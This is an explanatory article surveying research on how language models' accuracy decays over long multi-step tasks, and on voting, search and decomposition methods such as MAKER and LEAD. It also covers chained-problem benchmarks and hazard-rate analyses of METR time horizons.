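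Learning to check may itself prevent errors. Kang and colleagues trained two standard models on chains with either one candidate answer or six, with the same total number of tokens. Training on six raised accuracy by about 4 points more than training on one, and nearly all of that extra gain was in the first answer. Varying the share of chains with a real correction made no difference. Yu and colleagues found that small transformers that learned to judge steps also got better at producing them, even with checking switched off.

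### Easy clusters and rare transitions

Retrying helps only if the model eventually proposes the right step. Kim, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Metastable Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, describe a chain of thought as a random walk between statements. Easy steps, such as rearranging an equation, connect statements within a dense cluster. Rare steps, such as applying the right theorem, lead from one cluster to another. With K clusters of about M statements each, and a probability of about ε of taking a rare step where one is available, the expected number of steps to the goal is, up to logarithmic factors,

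T ≈ K · M / ε

The walk spends about 1/M of its time at statements with an exit, leaves from there with probability ε, and has to do this about K times. (Kim and colleagues call these transitions hard, but the model does take them occasionally, unlike a step that it gets wrong every time.)

In this model, every move is valid and the walk can always continue, so errors don't compound. The walk fails only by running out of time, and the expected time grows in proportion to the number of clusters. This may describe a thinking model stuck on a proof better than one adding numbers.

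Search can shorten the wait. Kim and colleagues' procedure starts several walks from the same statement, maps its cluster and records the moves that leave it. Making those moves ten times as likely cuts the expected wait to about a tenth, up to a limit. Favouring unlikely moves in general wouldn't work, because many of them stay inside the cluster. They also prove that a model can't make this improvement from local information alone. It has to explore far enough to learn which moves lead out of the cluster.

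By this account, training that narrows exploration has a drawback. In the mazes, Saha and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from 7.6% to 13.0%. But when software blocked moves into walls, the model reached 62.6% without reinforcement learning and only 39.2% with it. Reinforcement learning had taught the model to avoid illegal moves and turn back more often, but the model also tried fewer different routes.

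### Do the chains contain real search?

A chain of thought can look like a search even when the search doesn't affect the answer. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with four-in-a-row on a 4 × 9 board. They collected 9,696 reasoning traces from 14 models and used GPT-5 to convert each trace into a tree of the moves and replies the model had considered.

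The models looked ahead 1.78 moves on average, counting both players' moves, while estimates for people playing the same game are between 4 and 6. Models that built larger trees won more games because they considered more candidate moves, not because they looked further ahead. When Chen and colleagues tried to predict each model's choices, a rule that evaluated only the position right after each candidate move did better for every model than a rule that used the whole tree. Only the first rule was right in 1,236 cases, and only the second was right in 512.

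They also deleted parts of the reasoning and let three models choose again. Deleting everything about the chosen move changed the choice in 32–60% of turns. Restoring only the paragraphs about the move's immediate consequences reduced this to 2.5–4.5%, and restoring the deeper analysis as well made almost no further difference. So the choice did depend on the written reasoning, but mostly on the part about immediate consequences. However, a paragraph about the immediate move may repeat a verdict from the deeper analysis, in which case the deeper analysis mattered more than the test suggests.

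This result is from one game, and the human figure comes from a fitted model of behaviour, not from written reasoning. Looking ahead against an opponent also differs from noticing a contradiction and going back. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a branching chain of thought as proof that the model uses all its branches.

Even training on correct written steps doesn't guarantee that a model learns to search. In *Not All Thinking Is Created Equal*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) trained small four-layer transformers on statements of the form "A is B" and asked which of two items could be reached from a starting item. The training problems needed 3 to 6 links, and the test problems needed up to 12. One model learned to write out the shortest proof. Others used latent reasoning, feeding their internal numbers back into the network without turning them into text.

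The model that wrote proofs did well on short problems but had the worst results on longer ones. Its first step depended heavily on how many links led into and out of each neighbouring item, a shortcut that doesn't reliably identify the right path. The latent models did best. In one of them, Cheng and Zhang found a small circuit that looked up the items reachable from the current ones, added them to its internal state and repeated the process. Eight of the model's 20 components were enough to reproduce 91% of its choices on the longer problems.

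That circuit follows several paths at once, so it doesn't need to backtrack. The written proofs contained only the correct path, so the model had to pick the right branch immediately, much as in Bachmann and Nagarajan's star graph. Its training included no failed attempts and no reinforcement learning. The result therefore shows a risk of training on proofs without mistakes, but it is weaker evidence about thinking models that write out their dead ends. Latent reasoning models can also change their answers partway through. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) found that one such model switched its preferred answer in 32% of cases, and 52% of the switches ended on the right one.

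Models that do write out branches often choose badly between them. In *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search*, Ling, Huang and colleagues (2026) let a larger model choose only the first token of each step for a smaller one. These tokens made up 2.9% of the text but raised accuracy by 6.2% on average. They then built a search that runs at the end of each step within one chain. Software tries out openings such as "Wait", "So" and "Then", estimates how promising each is and how much closer it brings the solution, and picks one. This raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model by 3.5 points and shortened its answers by 23%. Some of the gain may come from the tests' 4,096-token limit, which penalises long detours.

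## Search spread over many samples and model calls

A thinking model that searches within one chain has to propose and check steps in a context that still contains its abandoned attempts. Ordinary software can take over part of this work by calling the model many times, comparing or testing the answers, and choosing what to include in the next call. If the software discards a wrong answer, later calls don't have it in their context, so it can't cause further mistakes.

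The simplest method is voting, where the software asks the model the same question several times and keeps the most common answer. In tree search, the software extends several unfinished solutions, scores them and continues from the best. In decomposition, each call handles one small piece of the task, and the software can apply voting to that piece or check the result before starting the next.

### What a vote does to the error rate

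Suppose a model gets each step right 99% of the time, and the software asks three times and takes the majority. If the errors are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least two of the three answers are wrong, which has probability

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

This error rate of 0.03% raises the 50% horizon from 69 steps to about 2,300. A majority of five raises it to about 70,000.

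Voting lowers accuracy on a step that the model usually gets wrong if the wrong answers are all the same. If the model is right 40% of the time, a majority of three samples is right 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³, or about 35%, of the time. A majority of five is right 32% of the time, and a majority of 101 only about 2%. If the other 60% is instead spread over many different wrong answers, a vote with enough samples will find the right one, because it only has to be more common than any single wrong answer.

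The errors also have to be independent. Suppose half of the model's 1% error rate comes from steps it gets wrong every time. Voting can remove the other half, but it can't bring the error rate below 0.5%, so the horizon can't exceed about 138 steps.

The stage at which the software votes also matters a lot. At 99% step accuracy, a chain of 500 steps is entirely right 0.7% of the time. If the software runs three complete chains and takes a majority of the final answers, at least two chains have to be right, which happens about 0.01% of the time. If it takes a majority of three after every step, the whole task succeeds 86% of the time. Both procedures take 1,500 steps, but voting after every step requires a task that the software can divide into steps with comparable answers.

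### Voting against written reasoning

On the adding task, Sinha and colleagues took a new vote on Gemma3 12B's direct answers at every turn, but voting helped little and performed far worse than a chain of thought that used the same number of tokens.

The voting experiment also tested the idea that larger models may get through more steps before failing because they contain several redundant circuits for the same operation, whose errors average out. Voting imitates that redundancy outside the model, but it didn't make the 12-billion-parameter model as reliable as a larger model answering directly.

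The small gain suggests that Gemma's errors were far from independent. A model that is right on 95% of turns has a 50% horizon of 14 turns, and a majority vote of three samples with independent errors would raise this to about 95 turns. All the samples on a turn see the same history, so if it contains wrong totals, self-conditioning affects all of them.

Voting had a more basic problem when each turn had two words instead of one, because none of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models could reliably do two steps in a direct answer. The right total was therefore probably not the most common answer, which is the one voting selects. Drawing more samples repeats the same short computation, whereas a written chain lets the network do a longer one.

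### A million moves without an error

Voting works much better when each call has an easy job. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, completed all of these moves with GPT-4.1 mini, a small standard model. Thinking models that had to write out the whole solution had failed beyond about eight disks, or 255 moves, according to *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), a summary by Cognizant, whose lab led the work.

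MAKER gives each call exactly one move. The prompt contains the rules, the previous move, the current position and a strategy that works for any even number of disks: if the previous move did not move the smallest disk, move that disk one peg clockwise, and otherwise make the only legal move that leaves it in place. The model answers with the next move and the resulting position, which go into the next prompt. The prompt at move 900,000 is as short as the prompt at move 10, so the model has no long history to distract it and no old mistakes to imitate.

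For each move, the software keeps asking until one answer is ahead of every other by k votes. Consider the case with only one possible wrong answer. Any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins has a mirror image, with every vote reversed, in which it loses. The winning sequence contains k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as its mirror image. This holds for every such pair, and therefore the chance of accepting the right answer is

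pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

At p = 0.99, each additional vote of lead makes the horizon about 99 times as long:

| Required lead (k) | Error per step | Horizon at 50% | Chance of completing 1,048,575 steps | Average votes per step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 69 | almost 0% | 1 |
| 2 | 0.01% | 6,800 | almost 0% | 2.04 |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 670,000 | 34% | 3.06 |
| 4 | 0.000001% | 67 million | 99% | 4.08 |

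For any fixed k, the success rate still falls exponentially with task length. But the k that a task needs grows only with the logarithm of its length, so the total number of calls for a task of s steps grows like s · ln(s). The votes for one step can run in parallel, so the waiting time grows in proportion to s. The multiplier for each extra vote is p/(1 − p), which falls to 9 at p = 0.9 and to 1.5 at p = 0.6.

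Meyerson and colleagues also calculated the cost when each call does m steps instead of one. The whole call is right with probability pᵐ, so correct answers become rarer as m grows, and the total cost rises by a factor of about 1/pᵐ⁻¹. At p = 0.99, using calls of 100 steps costs about 2.7 times as much as using single-step calls, and using calls of 1,000 steps costs about 23,000 times as much. At p = 0.999, calls of 1,000 steps cost only 2.7 times as much. The formula also leaves out the cost of sending the instructions again with every call. The case for splitting a task into single steps is therefore strong for a model that often makes mistakes, but much weaker for one that can already do hundreds of steps in one answer.

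### Discarding suspicious answers

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues measured several models' error rates on a random sample of moves. OpenAI's thinking model o3-mini had the lowest error rate of the proprietary models, but GPT-4.1 mini came close at a much lower price. By their formula, each move needed a lead of three votes, so the whole puzzle required more than 3.1 million calls. The shortest responses in the first round had 256 tokens, so the run must have produced roughly 800 million tokens or more. They wanted to test whether language models could carry out a very long plan, although any known algorithm for the puzzle would solve it at almost no cost.

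The software also discarded any response that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and queried the model again. Short responses were wrong about 0.1% of the time, compared with about 10% for responses of more than about 700 tokens. In one of these, the model misjudged which disks it could move, described three different moves as the only legal one, and kept contradicting itself until it hit a 2,048-token limit.

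Such responses were so rare that discarding them barely changed the average error rate, but they mattered because they tended to occur on the same steps. If errors had been independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on at most one or two steps in the entire puzzle. This happened far more often when the token limit was high and a program tried to repair badly formatted answers. Discarding the suspicious answers reduced the number of these double errors.

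Step 10,241 took 18 votes. The model had to read three stacks of disks written from bottom to top. In the wrong answers, it mistook disk 14, at the bottom of one stack, for the top disk and moved disk 13 onto that stack. Disk 13 appeared at the beginning of the list in some of these answers and at the end in others, so the wrong votes were split between two answers. Samples drawn after the decision confirmed that the right answer was the most common. Even so, the model came much closer to failing on this step than an average error rate of one in a thousand would suggest.

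Cognizant fairly describes the achievement as executing a known plan, because people supplied the strategy, divided the task into moves and made sure that a short list of disks contained everything the next call needed. In a preliminary experiment, Meyerson and colleagues let GPT-4.1 mini propose the divisions. Some calls split a multiplication into two simpler problems, others voted on the proposed splits, and others solved the pieces. With enough votes, the system got every product of two five-digit numbers right and about 95% of the six-digit ones. This is a step towards automating the plan, but multiplication, like the disk puzzle, has a standard method of dividing the work.

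### Steps that isolated calls get wrong

Checkers Jumping is a much shorter puzzle that the same approach can't solve reliably. A row of 2n + 1 cells has n red checkers on the left, n blue ones on the right and an empty cell between them. Checkers can only move forward, either by sliding into the empty cell or by jumping over one checker of the other colour into it, until the two colours have swapped places. With n = 13 this takes 195 moves, fewer than an eight-disk Tower of Hanoi needs.

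OpenAI's thinking model o4-mini never completed that puzzle with one move per call, even when the software required a lead of three votes. In March 2026, researchers developing a method called Lookahead-Enhanced Atomic Decomposition (LEAD) traced the failures to how the model recorded the board. It usually chose the right move but then wrote down the wrong board. When a moving checker joined a long block of the same colour, the model tended to leave one checker out. On one of the hardest steps, the researchers asked 50 times and got the right move every time, but the answers split 33 to 17 between two boards. At most one of these can be right, and if the wrong one is more common, additional votes make failure more certain.

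The mistake resembles the failure to count identical letters that Dai and Fan found in newer models. The system can't recover because the next call receives a board with a missing checker and no record of the earlier boards. Deleting the history protects the model from old mistakes in the text, but it also removes the evidence needed to detect a mistake in the current position.

LEAD restores some of that evidence. On each step, the model predicts the next eight moves and the board after each, instead of only the next one. Predictions from successive calls overlap, so the call at move 60 also covers moves 61 to 67. The software chooses each move by a vote among the predictions from the current call and a few recent ones, so a hard step no longer depends on a single prompt. On GPT-5.2's hardest step with n = 15, rollouts (runs of predicted moves) that started earlier gave the right result,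 even though asking for the step directly often didn't.

The table gives the share of puzzles that each model completed. Both columns with voting require a lead of three.

| Model | n | Moves | One move per call | With voting | LEAD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
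| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |

GPT-5.2 with voting never completed the puzzle at n = 15 but completed the longer one at n = 16 in 96% of attempts. A constant error rate per step would make the success rate fall as the puzzle grew, so a few particular boards must be responsible for this pattern.

Looking ahead slightly lowered o4-mini's accuracy on the average step, because predictions further ahead were less reliable, but it raised accuracy on the hardest steps. This is worthwhile when two or three bad steps cause most of the failures. It is less useful on the Tower of Hanoi, where the steps are much more alike.

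A simple program could also have caught many of these errors by counting the cells and rejecting any board of the wrong length, just as the MAKER software rejected any position that didn't contain each of the 20 disks exactly once. The Checkers Jumping results are therefore good evidence that voting alone isn't enough, but weaker evidence that single-step calls can't work there. Different steps were also hard for different models, so votes from several models might help where repeated votes from one model don't.

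### Complete attempts or a tree

If the software can score answers, it can pick the right one even when it isn't the most common. Best-of-N generates N complete solutions and keeps the one that a reward model (a network trained to score answers) rates highest. Tree search also scores unfinished solutions, so the software can abandon a bad beginning early and use the remaining computation elsewhere, which should help against compounding errors. However, Gan, Liao and Liu (2025) conclude in *Rethinking External Slow-Thinking* that the choice between best-of-N and tree search matters little when both use the same total computation.

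Their theory separates producing a right step from selecting it. If the software generates k candidates at each step, and the reward model keeps a right one with probability ε, the upper limit on the chance of a fully correct solution of L steps grows by a factor of

(ε · k)ᴸ

This is an improvement only if ε is greater than 1/k, so the reward model must choose better than chance. Tree search makes a selection at every step, so its selection errors compound too, whereas best-of-N selects only once, at the end. In tree search, a reward model that chooses correctly 99% of the time has a horizon of 69 steps, the same as a model with 99% step accuracy.

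Gan and colleagues then assume a perfect reward model and ask how many complete solutions best-of-N needs to match Monte Carlo tree search, a common form that decides where to explore partly at random. With b candidates at each branch, they get these costs, leaving out constant factors:

| Case | Best-of-N | Tree search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The tree extends only its deepest branch | b · L | b · L |
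| The tree grows every branch | L · b^(L/2) | b^L |

These figures compare upper limits on success, and the limit for best-of-N is very loose. Drawing N complete solutions makes it at most N times as likely that at least one is right, but the limit in the proof allows for Nᴸ times. Suppose a task has 100 steps and p = 0.9. If the software draws three candidates at each step and a perfect checker keeps a right one whenever there is one, the task succeeds about 90% of the time. Three complete solutions include a right one only 0.008% of the time, and best-of-N would need about 89,000 to match the step-by-step method. So when individual steps can be checked reliably, the two methods are far from equivalent on long tasks.

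The experiments by Gan and colleagues are more convincing, at least for short tasks. On GSM8K's school word problems and on PrOntoQA, a set of true-or-false logic questions, best-of-N with a reward model roughly matched tree search when both used similar amounts of computation. Its accuracy was slightly lower when both methods used the same number of reasoning steps, and equal or higher when both used the same number of model calls. Because these problems take only a few steps, few complete solutions are wasted, and an imperfect reward model has fewer chances to discard a good beginning. Majority voting without the reward model also improved with more samples on GSM8K, but not on PrOntoQA, where there are only two possible answers and all the wrong votes go to the same one.

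### Ten thousand agents and a proof checker

In mathematics, a computer can check a proof, which is a far better test than a reward model's score. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, proving that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, Live Science reported, and a computer checked it. If all the agents ran the whole time, they ran for a combined total of about 100 years.

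A proof checker such as Lean tests whether each line of a proof follows from earlier lines by fixed rules, regardless of how many agents agree with the proof or how persuasive it looks. If each of 10,000 independent attempts has a one in a thousand chance of success, at least one will almost certainly succeed, and the checker will identify it. A vote would select a correct proof only if the ten or so correct attempts agreed with each other more than any group of wrong ones did. Correct proofs of the same theorem are seldom identical line by line, so there may be no matching proofs to count.

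The software can also check each lemma (intermediate result) of a proof separately, which stops errors from compounding, just as a perfect check after every step does within one chain. Even if only one in ten attempts at a lemma succeeds, a proof with 1,000 lemmas takes about 10,000 attempts. The agents can work on many lemmas at once, and an accepted lemma stays correct no matter how long the proof becomes.

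The checker can't find the lemmas that lead to the theorem, though, and a correct lemma may turn out to be useless. People also have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended. The origin of the method for the Navier–Stokes proof is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took it up after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. The number of agents doesn't show how much of the success came from making many attempts and how much from long reasoning within each one.

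### When outside search can replace long thinking

The million-step run shows that a standard model can solve a very long task when it is split into many calls, each with a short chain of thought, instead of one enormous chain. Even at ten tokens per move, writing out the whole solution in one answer would take more than 10 million tokens, and a single wrong move would spoil it. Within each call, the model still reasoned in writing, typically working through the rule and the top disks before it gave a move.

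For this to work, the software must be able to identify where one step ends and fit everything relevant into a short description of the current state. The adding task meets both conditions, since a call needs only the current total, the next word and the dictionary. A large programming project usually doesn't, because a decision in one file can depend on a detail in another that the summary leaves out. Every call that reads the same incomplete summary is then likely to make the same mistake. A model with the full history in its context at least has a chance of going back to the detail.

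Thinking within each call becomes valuable when direct answers are unreliable. Suppose a task has 1,000 steps and the aim is to complete it 90% of the time. With one possible wrong answer per step, the voting formula gives:

| Accuracy of one answer | Required lead | Average votes per step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | impossible | no number is enough |
| 60% | 23 | 115 |
| 90% | 5 | 6 |

If thinking raises accuracy from 60% to 90%, it is worthwhile as long as each answer takes less than about 18 times as much compute. If it raises accuracy from 40% to 60%, it makes voting workable. So the poor result of voting on Gemma3's direct answers isn't evidence against voting on a thinking model's answers.

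The calculation changes when short answers are already very accurate. On the Tower of Hanoi, GPT-4.1 mini needed a lead of only three votes for each move. Meyerson and colleagues point out that thinking models priced higher per token than the ones they compared would have cost more even if they made no mistakes, because one answer per move would already cost more than about three from the smaller model.

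## Do thinking models beat the baseline?

Determining whether a model beats the baseline requires comparing its success on short tasks with its success on long ones. A single step count, such as GPT-5's 2,176 additions, is not enough.

### Chains of mathematics problems

*R-HORIZON* (2025), a benchmark from the Chinese company Meituan, builds long tasks by linking ordinary problems. Suppose, for illustration, that the answer to the first problem is 204 and the second problem contains the number 10. The benchmark replaces the 10 with a variable v and adds that v equals the first answer minus 194. The correct answer, 204, restores the original second problem, so linking doesn't make the mathematics harder. But a model that answered 205 would use 11 instead of 10 and usually get the second problem wrong too. The model works through the whole chain in one response, and the chain counts as solved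 only if every answer is right.

The expected accuracy is the product of the model's success rates on the separate problems. This is the compounding baseline, with each problem counted as one step. The table uses a simpler estimate, the average accuracy on single problems raised to the power of the chain's length. All the models in the table are thinking models.

| Model | Problems | Chain length | Accuracy on one problem | Baseline for the chain | Actual |
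| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | AIME 2025 | 5 | 87.3% | 51% | 24.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | AIME 2025 | 5 | 92.3% | 67% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | AIME 2024 | 5 | 93.7% | 72% | 69.2% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | MATH500 | 8 | 93.6% | 59% | 11.8% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | MATH500 | 16 | 93.6% | 35% | 0% |

Only Qwen3-235B on the 2024 exam comes close to the baseline. DeepSeek-R1's result on chains of five problems corresponds to about 76% accuracy per problem, compared with 87% when it gets them one at a time. *R-HORIZON* tested 25 thinking models and found that the gap between actual and expected accuracy grew with the number of problems. Larger models lost less accuracy than smaller ones.

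The difference between Qwen3's two results is odd, because it solves single problems from both exams about equally well. Perhaps the older exam was more common in its training data. The links preserve the original numbers, so a model that recognised a problem could fill in the missing number from memory without the previous answer.

Most of the additional failures in longer chains were mistakes within a problem. Mistakes in calculating the linking variable were much rarer. Models also often stopped after answering only some of the problems, which fails the chain even when their reasoning is correct. Models, even DeepSeek-R1, spent more tokens on early problems than on later ones.

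The models checked their work, but mostly within the current problem. In more than half of the problems, they didn't check any earlier problem. Doing so could help, because a wrong number carried forward can lead to a clearly wrong answer later. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a fractional answer to the third problem indicates an error, possibly in the second.

*R-HORIZON* concludes that each model has a limited effective reasoning length. Errors tended to occur 4,000–6,000 tokens into the reasoning for the 7-billion-parameter model and 8,000–10,000 tokens in for a 32-billion-parameter one. But the first error would also have a typical position if the error rate per token were constant. The growing gap from the baseline doesn't prove a limit either, because DeepSeek-R1's gap would widen over the first five problems even if it solved every problem in a chain at the same 76%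 rate. The results do show that these models are less reliable in a chain than their single-problem scores imply.

### Training on chains

Reinforcement learning usually rewards a model for solving one problem at a time. To see whether this explains the shortfall, *R-HORIZON* trained R1-Qwen-7B further on either single problems or chains of problems, in most cases rewarding only the last answer. It then tested the resulting models on chains of eight MATH500 problems.

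| Further training | Accuracy on one problem | Baseline for eight | Actual for eight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 93.6% | 59% | 11.8% |
| Single problems | 95.6% | 70% | 8.4% |
| Chains of two | 95.4% | 69% | 21.4% |
| Chains of four | 94.6% | 64% | 50.6% |
| Mixture of one to four | 96.8% | 77% | 47.8% |

Training on single problems made the model better at those but not at long chains. Training on chains of four problems narrowed the gap from 47 percentage points to 14, even though the test chains were twice as long. Training on chains of two also raised accuracy on single problems from the 2024 AIME to 65.4%, compared with 57.9% after training on single problems.

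After training on chains, the model wrote shorter responses, divided its tokens more evenly and looked back over longer distances more often. The first two changes would restore accuracy lost to poor token budgeting, and only the third is recovery from errors. The experiment doesn't separate their effects. Rewarding the model only when every answer in the chain was right, instead of just the last one, raised the score for chains of two from 21.4% to 26.8%.

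Much of the shortfall therefore seems to come from behavior learned in training on short tasks, which developers can change. However, none of these versions reached its baseline.

### Standard models on tasks of 5 to 50 steps

Chapra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark*, ran 6,000 trials on three tasks with much smaller steps. Each of five models attempted each task 40 times at each of ten lengths, from 5 to 50 steps. In the first task, the model rotates and rearranges a 3×3 grid of numbers. In the second, it updates seven variables that must always hold different digits. In the third, each step adds an alliance or a rivalry between two of ten agents. The model has to work out what this implies for the others (if A is allied with B and B with C, then A is allied with C) and finally state the relationship between two agents.

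The benchmark tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek's chat model, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B, none of which was a thinking model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has an optional thinking mode, but it doesn't work at temperature 0, which every trial used. The models were prompted to give the state after each step, so the benchmark measures standard models with a prompted chain of thought.

Chapra and colleagues fitted pᴺ to each model's results and report near-geometric decay, the discrete form of the baseline's exponential. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the fitted p was 0.929 on the grid (a 50% horizon of about 9 steps), 0.987 on the variables (about 53 steps) and 0.863 on the alliances (about 4.7 steps). No other model had a longer horizon on the alliances.

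The fit hides some large differences between short and long tasks. The next table shows the accuracy predicted at 25 steps by raising the accuracy at 5 steps to the fifth power. It leaves out results for models that solved almost nothing.

| Model | Task | At 5 steps | Predicted at 25 | Actual at 25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Grid | 57.5% | 6% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Grid | 65% | 12% | 17.5% |
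| DeepSeek | Grid | 70% | 17% | 22.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Variables | 97.5% | 88% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Variables | 55% | 5% | 25% |
| DeepSeek | Variables | 37.5% | 0.7% | 30% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Alliances | 35% | 0.5% | 5% |

Six of the seven results are above the prediction, but only DeepSeek's result on the variables is too far above it to be chance. With 40 attempts, most of these percentages are uncertain by 12 to 16 points either way, and raising the 5-step figure to the fifth power magnifies any error in it. DeepSeek did better at 20 steps (52.5%) than at 5, which no constant error rate can produce, so some of its failures must depend on something other than length.

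Some of the long successes also involved luck. Across the benchmark, 14.5% of correct final answers followed working that contained a mistake. In the variables task, an operation that overwrites a digit can delete an earlier mistake without the model detecting it. In the alliances task, 56% of Claude's correct answers followed wrong working. The question is about one pair of agents, so a guess will sometimes be right.

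These lucky answers also distort the horizon of 4.7 steps. The fitted curve predicts 48% accuracy at 5 steps and 0.06% at 50 steps, but Claude scored 35% and 5%. The few successes on long tasks raise the fitted p. The 5-step result alone implies a 50% horizon of about 3.3 steps. Both horizons are extrapolations, because the shortest task had five steps.

Claude solved none of 20 tasks at 15 steps, whether or not it was told to restate all the relationships after every update. Labelling each agent's position raised its success rate to 20%. Chapra and colleagues suspect that the transformer architecture causes the collapse, but acknowledge that good results from thinking models would count against this.

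### Half-lives on real tasks

Chained problems and grids are easy to lengthen, but they don't resemble most long work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* wouldn't count a thousand one-hour math problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could do them in parallel. METR's long tasks are typically more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new problems.

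The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, proposed a very simple explanation of METR's curves, which plot a model's success rate against human time. The hazard rate is the chance of failing at the next moment, given no failure so far. If it is the same for every minute of human time, success falls like the number of atoms in a radioactive sample:

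S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

Here S(t) is the chance of completing a task of length t, and T is the 50% time horizon, which Ord calls the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

The model predicts that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the measured horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

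In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the hypothesis of a constant hazard. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds a parameter k for how the hazard changes:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T)ᵏ)

With k = 1 the hazard is constant. Below 1 it falls as the task goes on, and above 1 it rises. Every agent had a k below 1, typically about 0.6, and the value for humans was about 0.37. The chance of success then depends on length as follows:

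| Task length | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Agents (k = 0.6) | Humans (k = 0.37) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| The 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four times the 50% horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% |

A falling hazard makes agents better than the constant model predicts on long tasks and worse on short ones. The difference grows large at high reliability. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours would have a 99% horizon of 1.7 minutes under a constant hazard, but only six seconds under a Weibull with k = 0.6. METR's log-logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long as the Weibull's. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are very uncertain.

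The values of k also changed little as models improved over the years. The improvement came from changes in the other parameter, which lowered the hazard by the same factor throughout a task. If thinking models differed from standard ones mainly in how well they recover from errors, k should have dropped when they appeared. The stable k seems to fit better with a steady rise in step accuracy, although the shape of these curves is poor evidence about what happens within a task.

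### A falling hazard without any recovery

Recovery from errors would make the hazard fall, as in the two-state model. But a mix of easy and hard tasks also makes the hazard fall, and it can raise success above the baseline even if the model repairs no errors.

Suppose half the tasks have a step accuracy of 0.99 and the other half 0.9. At 10 steps, the model completes 90% of the easy tasks and 35% of the hard ones, or 63% overall. Fitting one step accuracy to that overall result gives about 0.954, which predicts 10% success at 50 steps. The actual success rate at 50 steps is 31%, almost all of it from the easy tasks.

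The average chance of failure per step falls because runs on hard tasks tend to fail sooner, even though no individual task gets safer as it goes on. On the first step, the average is 5.5%. After 10 steps, 72% of the runs still free of mistakes are on easy tasks, so the chance of failure on the next step is 3.5%. After 50 steps, nearly all the surviving runs are on easy tasks, and the chance is about 1.1%.

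Ord raised this possibility in the 2025 essay, and in METR's data, tasks of similar length do vary widely in how hard they are for a model. GPT-5's 50% horizon is about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. If all these tasks were equally hard for it, most would have mixed results.

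Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated METR's time horizons from 228 tasks and 26 models, using a flexible curve to relate human time to difficulty for AI. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. A model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons grew tenfold. In the 2-to-30-minute range, the success rate barely falls as tasks get longer, so a survival curve will show a low hazard whether or not the model corrects any errors.

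### Running the same task twice

Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that no curve of this kind can show that the hazard falls within tasks, however good the data. If the tasks differ enough in difficulty, a Weibull curve with a fitted k of 0.6 is compatible with any k of 0.6 or more within individual tasks, including values above 1, which mean a rising hazard. In a simulation where every task had a constant hazard (k = 1), the fitted k was 0.53.

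Repeated runs of the same task can show whether its hazard changes as the task goes on. If each task has a constant hazard, completing a one-hour task twice is as likely as completing a two-hour task with the same hazard once, because both require two hours without a failure. This holds for easy and hard tasks, so it also holds for the average over a mixture of them. If the hazard falls during a task, both one-hour runs have to get through the risky beginning, so completing both is as likely as completing a single run of more than two hours. If the hazard rises, completing both is as likely as completing a single run of less than two hours.

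With the Weibull form, the equivalent length follows in two lines. A task with difficulty Z succeeds with probability exp(−Z·tᵏ), with the units of time chosen to keep the formula short. Two successes then have probability

exp(−2Z·tᵏ) = exp(−Z·(2^(1/k)·t)ᵏ)

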